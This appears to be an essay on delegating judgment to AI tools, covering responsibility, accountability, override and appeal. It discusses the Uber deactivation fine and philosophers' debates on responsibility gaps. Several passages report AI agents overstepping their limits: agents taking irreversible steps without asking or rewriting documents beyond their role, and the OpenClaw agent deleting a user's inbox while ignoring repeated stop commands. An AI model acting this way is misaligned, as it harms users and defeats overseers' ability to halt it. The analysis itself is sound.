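# Delegating Judgment to AI Tools: Human Responsibility, Review, Override and Appeal

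## What is handed over when an AI tool decides

Delegating judgment to an AI tool means letting software make or act on a decision that a person would otherwise have made. Individuals do this when an assistant answers their mail, companies when a program suspends a worker's account, and public agencies when a system works out who owes them money. Ministers also delegate to officials and employers to staff, and institutions have long checked this kind of delegation with instructions, sign-offs, supervisors, complaints procedures and courts. Most of these checks need some time between when a decision is made and when it takes effect, and software can cut that time to seconds.

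The delegator is the person or body that hands a decision over. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI tool, and the developer is the one that built it. The deployer may assign an overseer, a person who watches, approves or corrects what the tool does. An affected person is anyone the decision has consequences for. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on AI agents, distinguishes affected people from delegators because affected people can bear the consequences without having delegated anything. They therefore need their own ways to learn of a decision, contest it and get redress.

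### Where the judgment goes

Judgment can be delegated to a model, a platform or an institution. Delegation to a model is the simplest case. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic enabled its assistant Claude to send email from a user's Gmail account as well as write it. Claude asks before sending by default, according to Digital Trends' *Claude can now reply to and send Gmail messages on your behalf*, but users can turn this confirmation off, and administrators of workplace accounts decide whether their members can do so. The user both delegates to Claude and oversees it, and the people who receive the email are affected.

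In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber about €825 million for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), a suspicion of fraud or a customer rating below a threshold triggered the deactivation. It was temporary after a first flag and permanent if ratings stayed low, and the regulator found that no person was involved. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. The company says it ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, and that its current policies include human review and a way to dispute a suspension, as reported in Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

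An institution such as a benefits agency might use software to compare past payments with income records and send out demands for the difference. Judgment has then been handed over twice, first when a legislature gave the agency the power to claim debts, and again when the agency gave software the job of finding them. The British exams regulator Ofqual is a real case with the same structure. In 2020 it used an algorithm to standardise school grades using each school's past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recounts in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

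### Carrying out, deciding and advising

A standing order at a bank carries out a decision the account holder has already made by fixing the payee, the sum and the date. Software makes a decision when something that matters to the outcome is not settled until the software runs. Uber's threshold doesn't fit neatly into either category. Somebody at the company decided about drivers in general by choosing the rule, but according to the regulator's findings, nobody decided about the particular driver whose rating had dropped.

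AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through several actions of their own, are left to decide much more than a tool that applies a threshold. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, define delegation as a transfer of the authority to execute a task, and point out that it also transfers considerable discretion over how to do it. When people ask an agent to "fix a piece of code", they leave it to interpret the request, choose the steps and report on them.

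The other distinction is between a tool that advises and one that decides or acts. Zhu and Cai treat it as a scale of delegated authority, from recommendation, through reversible action with a person's approval, to direct action. For example, an email assistant that only drafts replies is advising, but it acts once it can send them itself.

Tools do not always stay at the point on this scale that the delegator chose. From 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, Mittal and colleagues extracted 6,623 complaints about how an agent had carried out delegated work. In 276 of them the agent had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and in 52 it had gone outside its assigned role; one user who wanted only recommendations found whole sections of a document rewritten. These counts show that agents sometimes exceed what was delegated, but they are weak evidence of how often. The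 same researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures these users had met most often bore no relation to those reported most often on Reddit.

A tool's advice can also become the decision in practice, without any change to the software. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began to use a tool that rated suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that in practice they frequently followed the rating. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this pattern and recommends that deployers presume a process to be automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The Durham example is limited evidence, since the EDPS gives no rate of agreement and officers who agreed with a score may have had their own reasons. Still, it shows why a person's presence is not enough to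 establish that the person made the decision. From here on, "automated decision" means one reached without a person's meaningful involvement, whoever signs it, although the legal tests are narrower.

### Five ways of being responsible

The word "responsible" has several senses, and people often switch between them in disputes about AI. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates these senses with a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. To illustrate the scheme, suppose a courier delivers meals for a platform with a rule like Uber's, and the software suspends the courier's account for suspected fraud.

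Causing the outcome is the loosest sense of responsibility. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By this test, the fraud score caused the suspension, and so did the manager who chose the cut-off and the customer who reported a missing meal. A duty of care comes with a role and exists before anything goes wrong. Someone at the platform has, or should have, the job of making sure suspensions are fair.

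Blame requires more than either of these. The person must have been a cause of the result, had a practical choice, been able to foresee the result, and fallen short of the care owed to others. Liability to pay depends instead on legal rules. To win a negligence claim, for instance, the courier would have to show that the platform owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the duty's scope.

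That leaves answerability, which means being the person from whom others can rightly demand an explanation and a justification, whether or not that person is at fault. In *Blame My AI Agent*, a column about handing an inbox over to software, Siegler (2026) predicts a new excuse, "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me." This explains why the message went unread, but the sender wanted an answer from the owner of the inbox, and can still ask why the owner relied on the agent for messages of that kind.

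Porter and colleagues tie the demand for reasons to authorship, so that it is fair to ask only people who had control and could foresee what would happen. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) allows a wider basis. It gives the examples of a captain, who is responsible for everything that happens on the ship, and a parent, who is responsible for a child's behaviour, though neither need have caused the event. The wider basis suits delegation better, because people delegate so that they don't have to attend to each step. If not knowing about a step removed the duty to explain it, every delegation would remove that duty.

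Researchers disagree about how much a delegator can hand over to an AI tool. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, whether the recipient is a human or an AI. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have only tasks. They argue that it can bear neither legal nor moral duties, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise than it does, and that talk of transferring duties to it can help people evade their own. The DeepMind definition is unremarkable when the recipient is human, but Porter and colleagues have the stronger case for software, at least as the law stands: the task and the discretion pass to the tool, and the duties stay with people and organisations. Whether this leaves some harms for which nobody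 is responsible, the so-called responsibility gap, is a separate dispute.

### Accountability

Accountability is narrower than responsibility, because it needs a second party. The standard definition comes from Mark Bovens's 2007 article on European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. An actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can be a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

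Bovens does not count publishing information as enough for accountability, since transparency need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. Being held to account differs from volunteering information because consequences are possible, even if none follow. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as having to explain oneself on television. A body other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and leaves parliament to apply the pressure. The forum also need not be the party that delegated the power, since courts judge officials they did not appoint.

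In the Uber case, the company was the actor, the Dutch regulator was the forum, and all the elements of accountability in Bovens's sense were present. The regulator investigated, judged and fined the company, but it did so in 2026, about four years after Uber says the practices ended. Accountability in this sense comes after the decision. Bovens counts prevention among its uses, and it can make the next deployer more careful, but it does not stop the current decision from taking effect.

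### From intention to finality

Checks on a particular decision must take place while it is under way. A decision starts as an intention, becomes an instruction, is carried out, affects somebody, and eventually reaches a point after which nobody can undo it. Four terms describe what people can do along the way. In a review, a person examines a tool's output or planned action and has the power to change it. Approval is a review that must take place before the action goes ahead. In an override, the people who run the tool stop, change or undo an action. In an appeal, an affected person demands that someone with the power to change a decision decide it again.

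| Step | The courier's suspension | What can still intervene | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | A manager wants to stop a suspected fraud | Second thoughts | Delegator |
| Instruction | The manager orders the suspension | Limits on the order; approval before it runs | Delegator, or an overseer |
| Execution | The system blocks the account | Override, by stopping it | Overseer |
| Effect | The courier can take no orders | Override, by undoing it; appeal | Overseer; affected person |
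| Finality | The week's earnings are gone | Compensation and accountability only | Court or regulator |

The gap between execution and finality depends on the action. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible, so an outgoing email is final almost as soon as it is sent. A suspension is only partly reversible, because a platform can restore the account at any time but cannot give back the week the user lost. Other people's reactions can also make an action irreversible. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* mentions a reported incident in which an agent escalated its user's dispute with an insurer, and the insurer reopened its investigation.

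Approval has to come before the decision that matters. Zhu and Cai list approval prompts that arrive after that decision among the ways human control fails. A user who approves every outgoing reply has not reviewed the agent's choice of which messages to answer.

An override is useful only if it takes effect in time. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* recounts how, in February 2026, the mail agent OpenClaw began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's AI laboratory, even though she had told it to "confirm before acting". A screenshot described on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog shows her asking what the agent was doing at 6:00 pm, telling it to stop at 6:01 and 6:02, and typing "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the commands kept running. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

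### What the lost time contained

If people handled the courier's case without an AI tool, several of them would have a chance to stop a mistake simply by being involved, even though none of them is there as a safeguard. A manager might read on a Friday that a customer's meal never arrived and intend to suspend the courier. By Monday, the manager might have noticed that this is the first complaint in two years. The dispatcher who receives the suspension order might object that police had closed the street that evening. Someone might phone the courier about the suspension and hear the courier's side.

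When software makes the decision instead, the complaint raises the fraud score above the cut-off and the account is blocked within a second. The manager formed the intention months earlier, about couriers in general, and cannot reconsider it for this courier because the manager does not know the case exists. The dispatcher cannot object to an order the dispatcher never receives. The courier learns of the suspension when the app no longer offers any work. Engadget's *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers* quotes Monique Verdier, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair, on the drivers who complained: "From one moment to the next, they no longer had any income through Uber."

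This version has no approval step unless somebody has built one in. An overseer can override the decision only if they happen to look at it. The courier can still appeal, but only after the loss has begun, and only if they know what there is to appeal against. According to IO+, the regulator found that Uber had not adequately told drivers that the decisions were automated, so drivers could not meaningfully contest them.

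The fast version has some merit. If the courier really is stealing meals, other customers lose their dinners during a weekend's delay, and a manager given three days to think may not use them. Time alone does not provide a check on the decision, either. Ofqual had an external advisory group for its grading algorithm, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it.

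## Whether anyone is responsible when no person made the decision

Several philosophers argue that sometimes no one is responsible for harm done by software, even if the software takes over only the task and the duties stay with people. They argue that some systems act in ways that nobody controls or foresees, so the harm can fall into a responsibility gap, where it seems fitting to hold someone responsible but no one meets the conditions.

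*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the leader of a research group who lets an AI agent manage her mail. The agent handles dozens of items an hour and eventually forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong correspondent. Suppose that a colleague had sent her the manuscript in confidence, and that the agent passed it to a journalist who was asking about the same subject. Suppose too that nobody was careless. The leader had told the agent to keep unpublished work confidential and checked its mail every week. The developer had tested the agent thoroughly and warned buyers that it could misjudge a request.

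### The argument for a gap

The usual argument comes from two papers, one about learning machines in general and one about weapons. It has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Neither the developer nor the user of a learning or autonomous system has enough control over what it does in a particular case, or enough foresight of it.
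3. Nobody can properly blame the system itself.
4. So no one is responsible for some of the harm that such systems do.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the problem its name. Matthias argues that an operating manual transfers control of a machine from the manufacturer to the operator because it describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. This division of responsibility breaks down when a machine learns while it works. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift changed its own settings after installation. Better engineering would not remove such errors,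 because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned and acts for its own reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame the programmers if they warned buyers that the weapon might choose wrong targets. A system that makes its own choices can also depart from what its programmers wanted, and he compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer sent the weapon into battle but did not determine its choice. As for the machine itself, Sparrow holds that blame makes sense only for something that people could punish, and that only something that can suffer can be punished.

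Matthias and Sparrow both consider the remedy of having a person check each decision. Matthias says that some machines are used because no expert is available to check, as with a cancer test for remote areas, and that others work too fast for anyone to follow. Sparrow thinks human approval will be dropped as battles speed up, because a weapon that waits for it will lose to one that does not.

They draw different conclusions, however. Matthias believes that societies cannot do without learning machines and must find a new way of dealing with the gap. Sparrow believes that respect for an enemy requires someone to take responsibility for each death, so using the weapon is wrong if nobody can.

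### What people need to control and foresee

The claim that developers and users lack foresight holds for particular outcomes, but much less for kinds of outcome. The group leader could not foresee that her agent would send this manuscript to this journalist, but she could certainly foresee that an agent with access to confidential files might disclose one. People usually judge carelessness by whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. A driver who neglects the brakes is to blame for a crash even without having known where it would happen. Matthias nearly concedes this when he notes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without advertising its dangers, but he sets the point aside as a different matter.

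Some deny that there is a responsibility gap when no person made the decision. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and argues more generally that people can be responsible because they are in command. Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, challenges those who believe in the gap to say exactly when it occurs and why it would be so troubling if it did. On views of this kind, ordinary duties of care already apply to AI tools, and people are responsible for the decision to use one.

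Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land off target, and remains responsible if one does. Sparrow doubts that the same is true of an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon. People value such weapons for being more reliable than shells, he argues, so their autonomy cannot just be unpredictability. He is right about autonomy, but this does not show that the officer isn't responsible. Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers suggests that the officer is. Children make choices in battle but cannot bear full responsibility for them, and he concludes that nobody is responsible when child armies kill civilians. It seems more natural to blame the commander who sent the children, and to blame him more severely because they could not bear the responsibility themselves.

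The deniers therefore have good answers wherever someone deployed a tool recklessly or carelessly. Their answers are weaker for the colleague whose manuscript leaked, because in that case using the agent was reasonable and everyone took care. They can say that the leak was an accident, and accidents with no one to blame are familiar. Matthias himself gives an example that involves no machine learning, in which a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. A harm with no one to blame leaves a responsibility gap only if there is also a reason to think that someone ought to be responsible. The colleague, who trusted the leader with a secret, seems to have such a reason.

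### Whether a machine, or a volunteer, could take the blame

Some philosophers question whether machines are unfit for responsibility. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI systems with companies, which are also non-human agents that pursue goals. People hold companies responsible even though companies feel no pain. List tentatively concludes that an AI system could be a responsible agent under certain conditions. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability to another party. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues more broadly that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new kinds of technology.

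The comparison with companies weakens Sparrow's requirement that a responsible party be able to suffer, but it does little to show that the mail agent could be responsible for leaking the manuscript. When a company does wrong, people inside it can consider the complaint, apologise and change the policy, and the company can pay compensation from its own money. The mail agent has none of these. Someone can usefully change its settings so that it does not repeat the mistake, but nobody would owe the colleague an explanation.

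Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous machines do. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. Their proposal would give victims somebody to address. It is less clear that the volunteer would be blameworthy, because agreeing in advance to take the blame for an act does not make a person guilty of it.

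### How much it matters if nobody is to blame

Danaher (2016) argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that people who suffer harm look for someone who deserves punishment, and that as robots cause more of the harm, they will often find no one who does. Compensation would not satisfy this desire for punishment. One danger is that people will punish whoever happens to be nearest. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) share this worry about scapegoats in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They also warn that if designers and operators can regularly excuse themselves, they have less reason to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

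Danaher later defended leaving some responsibility gaps open. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that when every option sacrifices something morally important, handing some of these decisions to machines can spare people the burden of having made them. This argument does not extend to the mail agent, because it could have kept the manuscript confidential without wronging anybody.

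The philosophers Simpson and Müller make a more general case for tolerance, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss at length. People accept that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think people can accept the same from AI, provided its use reduces the overall risk, the risk to each person is as small as possible, and the failure rate is as low as technology allows.

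Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some harms without a culprit are acceptable. But they object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, as engineers and courts have for bridges, so appealing to it assumes what is in dispute. They also worry that the standard "as low as technology allows" leaves engineers to judge their own conduct. In medical negligence cases, courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions about acceptable practice. These are good reasons for caution about who sets the standard, but they don't refute Simpson and Müller's main point that once a fair standard exists and people meet it, the absence of a culprit is not in itself an injustice.

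### Four gaps instead of one

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several problems. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci separate four.

A *culpability gap* opens when a harm was avoidable but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A self-driving car may depend on its driver, its manufacturer, two software suppliers, data from other drivers, and the agencies that license drivers and regulate traffic. Each may have contributed to a crash that none of them could reasonably have predicted. Matthias and Sparrow describe this gap, but it is older than machines that learn. Large companies and bureaucracies have long caused harms to which many people each contributed a little. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

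A *moral accountability gap* arises when people become less able to explain their actions to one another. For example, a doctor might rely on an AI diagnosis that she cannot explain to her patient, or even to herself. She may have done nothing wrong, but she can no longer fully explain why she acted as she did.

A *public accountability gap* exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. Caseworkers used to exercise discretion face to face. When an agency automates its decisions, much of that discretion moves to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and seldom face public questioning. Some contractors that ran welfare systems for US states could not or would not explain the systems' errors.

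The *active responsibility gap* arises before any harm occurs, when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm or cannot bring themselves to fulfil it. For example, a technology manager may believe that protecting users' privacy is not her job, or soldiers may know the law of war but lack the training to resist pressure to misuse a new weapon.

These gaps need different remedies. Insurance could compensate the colleague without anyone explaining the leak to her. A more transparent agent might let people explain the leak afterwards without enabling anyone to prevent it. Blame does not always require transparency, either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue, as the deniers do, that a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission can be culpable for the civilians it kills, however opaque the system is.

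### Meaningful human control

One could design systems so that someone is always responsible for the harm they cause, rather than look for a responsible person afterward. This is the idea behind meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Under their definition, people can control a system without operating or even watching it, as long as the system meets two conditions.

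The first is *tracking*. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. It passes if it would have behaved differently had those reasons been different. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that a self-driving car could pass without a supervisor if it keeps to a dedicated lane with readable signs and fairly predictable traffic. A car that brakes, merges and yields correctly can still fail if it hurries because it does not respond to the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The mail agent could fail in the same way over a week. Baum and colleagues imagine it declining meetings, each for a sensible reason, until students are cut off from supervision, which their professor would never have wanted.

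The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person in the chain of design and use must understand what the system can and cannot do, recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its behaviour, and be able to meet that responsibility. A doctor meets this condition if she understands a diagnostic system well enough to explain her decision to the patient, and is willing to do so. A self-driving car fails it if the company's managers know how to prevent crashes but do not care enough, while the drivers care but lack the skill, because no single person has both the ability and the concern that responsibility requires.

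Applying these conditions to a real accident widens the search for who is responsible. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars, with an operator on board, killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the operator, who could have intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point to Uber, which chose to test features that were not yet safe on public roads, and to the state authorities, who permitted the tests to attract technology companies. They see at least a preliminary case for blaming all three, because the car's behaviour depended on the plans of Uber and the state as well as on the operator's reactions.

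Tracking is difficult to use for assigning responsibility because some moral reasons, such as the reason to prevent suffering, may apply to everybody. If a system responds to a reason that everyone shares, that response cannot show which person is responsible for it. Veluwenkamp raises this problem in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* and concludes that the approach works only if the relevant reasons belong to particular people. Baum and colleagues accept the point and tie the reasons to roles. The group leader has to protect the manuscript because she received it in confidence and belongs to an institution with rules about confidential material. This solves the problem only where somebody occupies a suitable role, which is a narrower range of cases than the original theory aimed to cover.

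The two conditions are also limited because a well-designed system can meet both and still do harm. If the mail agent normally respected confidentiality and its owner understood it well, both conditions may have held when the manuscript leaked, but that wouldn't settle what she owes her colleague.

### Answering without being at fault

Kiener, who co-wrote *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argues that she owes an answer even if she did nothing wrong. He calls this strict moral answerability, taking "strict" from criminal law, where some offences require no proof of intention, recklessness or negligence. Here the consequence is answerability rather than blame.

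Baum and colleagues base the argument on roles. Anyone who takes on a role must guard against certain kinds of harm, as a driver must guard against collisions. When people carry out a role through an AI agent, they guard against those harms by setting the terms on which it acts (a "normative agenda"), inspecting what it does and revising the terms. If nobody can oversee an agent in this way, people have a duty not to deploy it. If one of those harms occurs, the people the role was meant to protect may demand an answer from whoever holds the role.

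The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that this goes too far. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. They have no such opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Kiener agrees that answerability requires an opportunity but distinguishes two kinds. One is the chance to notice a reason at the moment of acting, which the group leader lacked because she was not involved. The other is the earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm, which she had when she set up the agent and each time she inspected its work. Taking precautions counts as responding to the reasons against the harm, because people take precautions for those reasons.

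This reply is persuasive, and it would explain why a captain answers for the whole ship. Its weak point is the phrase "harm of that type". If types are described broadly enough, almost any harm belongs to one that someone could have taken precautions against, and people would then have to answer for everything. People's roles limit this to some extent, but roles in the use of AI agents are new and often vague. The account also covers only a single, identifiable person who supervises one or more agents. Baum and colleagues say that extending it to institutions needs further work, so it does not yet settle who should answer to a courier suspended by a platform's software.

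Where it does apply, the leader can justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or excuse it by conceding the wrong but showing that it would be unfair to blame her. She may also have to apologise. Blame comes into question only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. Her colleague may demand an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent forwarded the file. If the agent failed to follow reasonable instructions, the developer may have to answer too, but this does not reduce the leader's own duty to answer. Baum and colleagues hold that one person's responsibility does not leave less for others. They expect the usual problem to be that many people must answer, and the practical question to be whom to ask first.

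#### Luck and the illusion of control

Two group leaders could give their agents the same instructions and inspect them equally often. If only one receives an unusual request and her agent leaks a manuscript, only she has to face an angry colleague. Baum and colleagues seem to make responsibility depend on moral luck, that is, circumstances beyond a person's control that affect how others may judge her.

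They reply that bad luck does not put a leader at fault. Both leaders are answerable for how their agents behave within their roles, whether or not things go well, and the unlucky one can offer the excuse that she could not reasonably have anticipated the request. They also hold that anyone with a role has to accept some luck. This reply is more convincing about blame than about the burden of answering, because giving an account can take time and damage a reputation, and in practice only the unlucky leader will have to do it. Still, the colleague did not choose the agent and is unluckier than either leader, so it seems fair for the burden to fall on the person who benefited from the agent.

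The other objection is that written instructions, logs and scheduled inspections can create an illusion of control. An organisation could produce all the documents without anyone reading them, and use them to make an uncontrolled system look legitimate. Baum and colleagues concede that their account doesn't make this impossible, and claim only that it makes the pretence easier to detect. Under their account, instructions must express reasons rather than list boxes to tick, and inspections must examine the pattern of the agent's actions over time. The overseer also remains answerable whether or not she followed the formal steps. This last feature is the most useful, because it prevents her from using the paperwork to avoid responsibility. But it works only if someone presses for an answer, and they acknowledge that the people affected may lack the recognised standing or the resources to do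 so.

### One leak and its verdicts

Only Baum and colleagues discuss the mail agent. The other verdicts below come from applying each view to the version of the leak in which everyone was careful.

| View | Verdict on the leak |
|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody is responsible, because neither the leader nor the developer had enough control |
| Sparrow | If the agent really chose for itself, nobody is to blame; his ban concerns killing in war and need not extend to mail |
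| Himmelreich | The leader can be responsible, because the agent was under her command |
| Königs | If there is a gap here, it still needs showing why it is a serious problem |
| Tigard | There is no gap, because practices of responsibility can adapt to the agent |
| List | The agent could bear responsibility only if it functioned as a moral agent; otherwise someone should take over the liability |
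| Danaher | The colleague may want to see someone punished, and nobody deserves it |
| Champagne and Tonkens | Someone of high standing could have accepted responsibility beforehand |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | There may be no culprit, but it is a separate question whether anyone can explain the leak, and whether everyone had recognised their duty to prevent it |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | It depends on whether the agent responded to the duty of confidence, and whether someone understood it and accepted responsibility for it |
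| Baum and colleagues | The leader must answer, without necessarily being to blame; the developer must too, if the agent failed to follow her instructions |

These views differ less if somebody was careless. If the leader had given the agent all her files and never mentioned confidentiality, the deniers would blame her for how she used it, and Baum and colleagues would blame her for inadequate instructions unless she had an excuse. Matthias could still say that she did not control the message, but that would no longer be much of a defence. If the developer had instead sold an agent that routinely ignored instructions to keep files private, it would bear most of the blame.

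When everyone took care, the views differ mainly over whether the leader may treat the matter as closed. A denier can let her say that she acted reasonably and that this was an accident. But to support that, she has to tell her colleague what access the agent had, what she told it and how often she checked. So even if nobody was at fault, she has to give this account before anyone can know that.

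## Which judgments people have reason to keep

The group leader has to answer for her agent partly because she chose which mail to give it and could have kept some for herself. The simplest reason to keep a decision is that the tool would make it badly, but that reason weakens as tools improve. It is harder to say whether people should keep any decisions that a tool would make well.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, found no general justification for a right to have a person decide when the state grants benefits or uses coercion. He proposes instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which is a right to a sound tool that respects due process, privacy and equality. This right would let people challenge how the tool performs across many cases, but it would not guarantee anyone a correct result.

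### What it costs to refuse a good tool

People also make bad decisions that harm others. Huq cites a 2016 estimate by Berk, Sorenson and Barnes that replacing judges' decisions with a forecasting tool could cut the share of repeat offenders among released domestic violence defendants from 20% to 10%. He also points to federal sentencing in the United States, where the Supreme Court began freeing judges in 2005 from binding guidelines that were in effect a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities. A 2018 study found that predictions became less accurate overall when probation officers overrode a risk assessment tool.

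Most of this evidence predates language models and concerns tools that predict one measurable thing, such as reoffending. When judges differ, one may have noticed something relevant that the guidelines left out rather than made an error, though Huq doubts this explanation.

The evidence on language models is more mixed and goes out of date quickly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 extracted formal information, such as dates and parties, with over 97% accuracy, but the models averaged below 40% on substantive legal analysis. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

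If the tool makes better decisions than a person, anyone who still wants a person to decide has to justify that to the people the tool would have treated correctly.

### Reasons from someone who can change their mind

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one official looked into the result. Her case suggests that affected people need both an explanation and a chance to reply to someone who might change the decision because of what they say. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a tool for allocating humanitarian aid, makes this a rule. The tool may queue cases for human review but may not reject anybody by itself, so the final decision stays with a person who can be asked for reasons.

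Huq replies that states make many decisions without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He argues that machine decisions do have reasons, which people supply when they design the tool. He also warns that individual review can increase the total number of errors, because the people who complain are not always those the tool has wronged. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines wealthy parents who contest their children's deservedly low grades and persuade fallible people to raise them. He would rather improve the tool for everyone than correct it one case at a time.

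The warning about who complains is serious, but Taylor still has a claim. She knew the database had something wrong about her, and the tool's good record with other applicants didn't make it right about her. Huq points out that criminal courts also tolerate some wrongful convictions, but those courts let the convicted person appeal.

It is less clear that the listener must be human, since a language model can read a reply and change its output. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used 20 model configurations as judges. It varied their size and reasoning settings because earlier research had found that both affect how easily a model is persuaded. The success of a reply may therefore depend on which model reads it, although human judges also differ in how easily they are persuaded.

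A model's stated reasons may be a poor guide to whether its decision is right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found almost no relationship between the quality of a model's reasoning and whether its prediction matched the court's ruling. A claimant who receives a well-argued refusal from such a model can't take the argument as a sign that the refusal is right.

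Better models might fix this. The wish to hear from a person would remain, but Huq thinks it may be little more than an aesthetic preference. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* adds that the public's preference for human decisions may fade in time. It may, but if only people can owe an explanation, as the previous section argued, a tool still would not owe one.

### Exceptions and mercy

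A benefits office might stop payments to anyone who misses an appointment. One claimant missed hers because her child was in hospital, and another forgot his a week after his wife's funeral. A tool that stops both payments has applied the rule correctly. The second claimant can only ask for mercy, but the first has a case for an exception, because the rule is meant to catch people who are not cooperating and she was not one of them.

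Tools may miss both kinds of case. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what people can quantify, and that leaving out the rest changes the decision itself. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetically the case materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the defendant's portrayal did not.

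Deciding without mercy is hard to call a defect. A sympathetic defendant is no less guilty, and the discretion that lets an official be merciful also lets him favour people who resemble him. Judges gained room for exceptions after 2005, and the disparities grew. Huq adds that nobody is entitled to mercy, so it makes a poor basis for a right. Some rules also exclude exceptions deliberately. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour, unlike an instruction to drive reasonably, is meant to apply regardless of the driver's other circumstances.

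Huq is right about mercy as a right, but people can still prefer to live under institutions in which somebody can grant it. That does not require a person in every case. The benefits office could let the tool apply the rule, give an official the power to depart from it, and record each departure so that others can check for favouritism. Huq also concedes that machines should not make decisions that involve morally charged judgments. This concession goes further than it first appears, because whether a rule's purpose covers a mother at a hospital bedside is often such a judgment.

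### Power that the public can question

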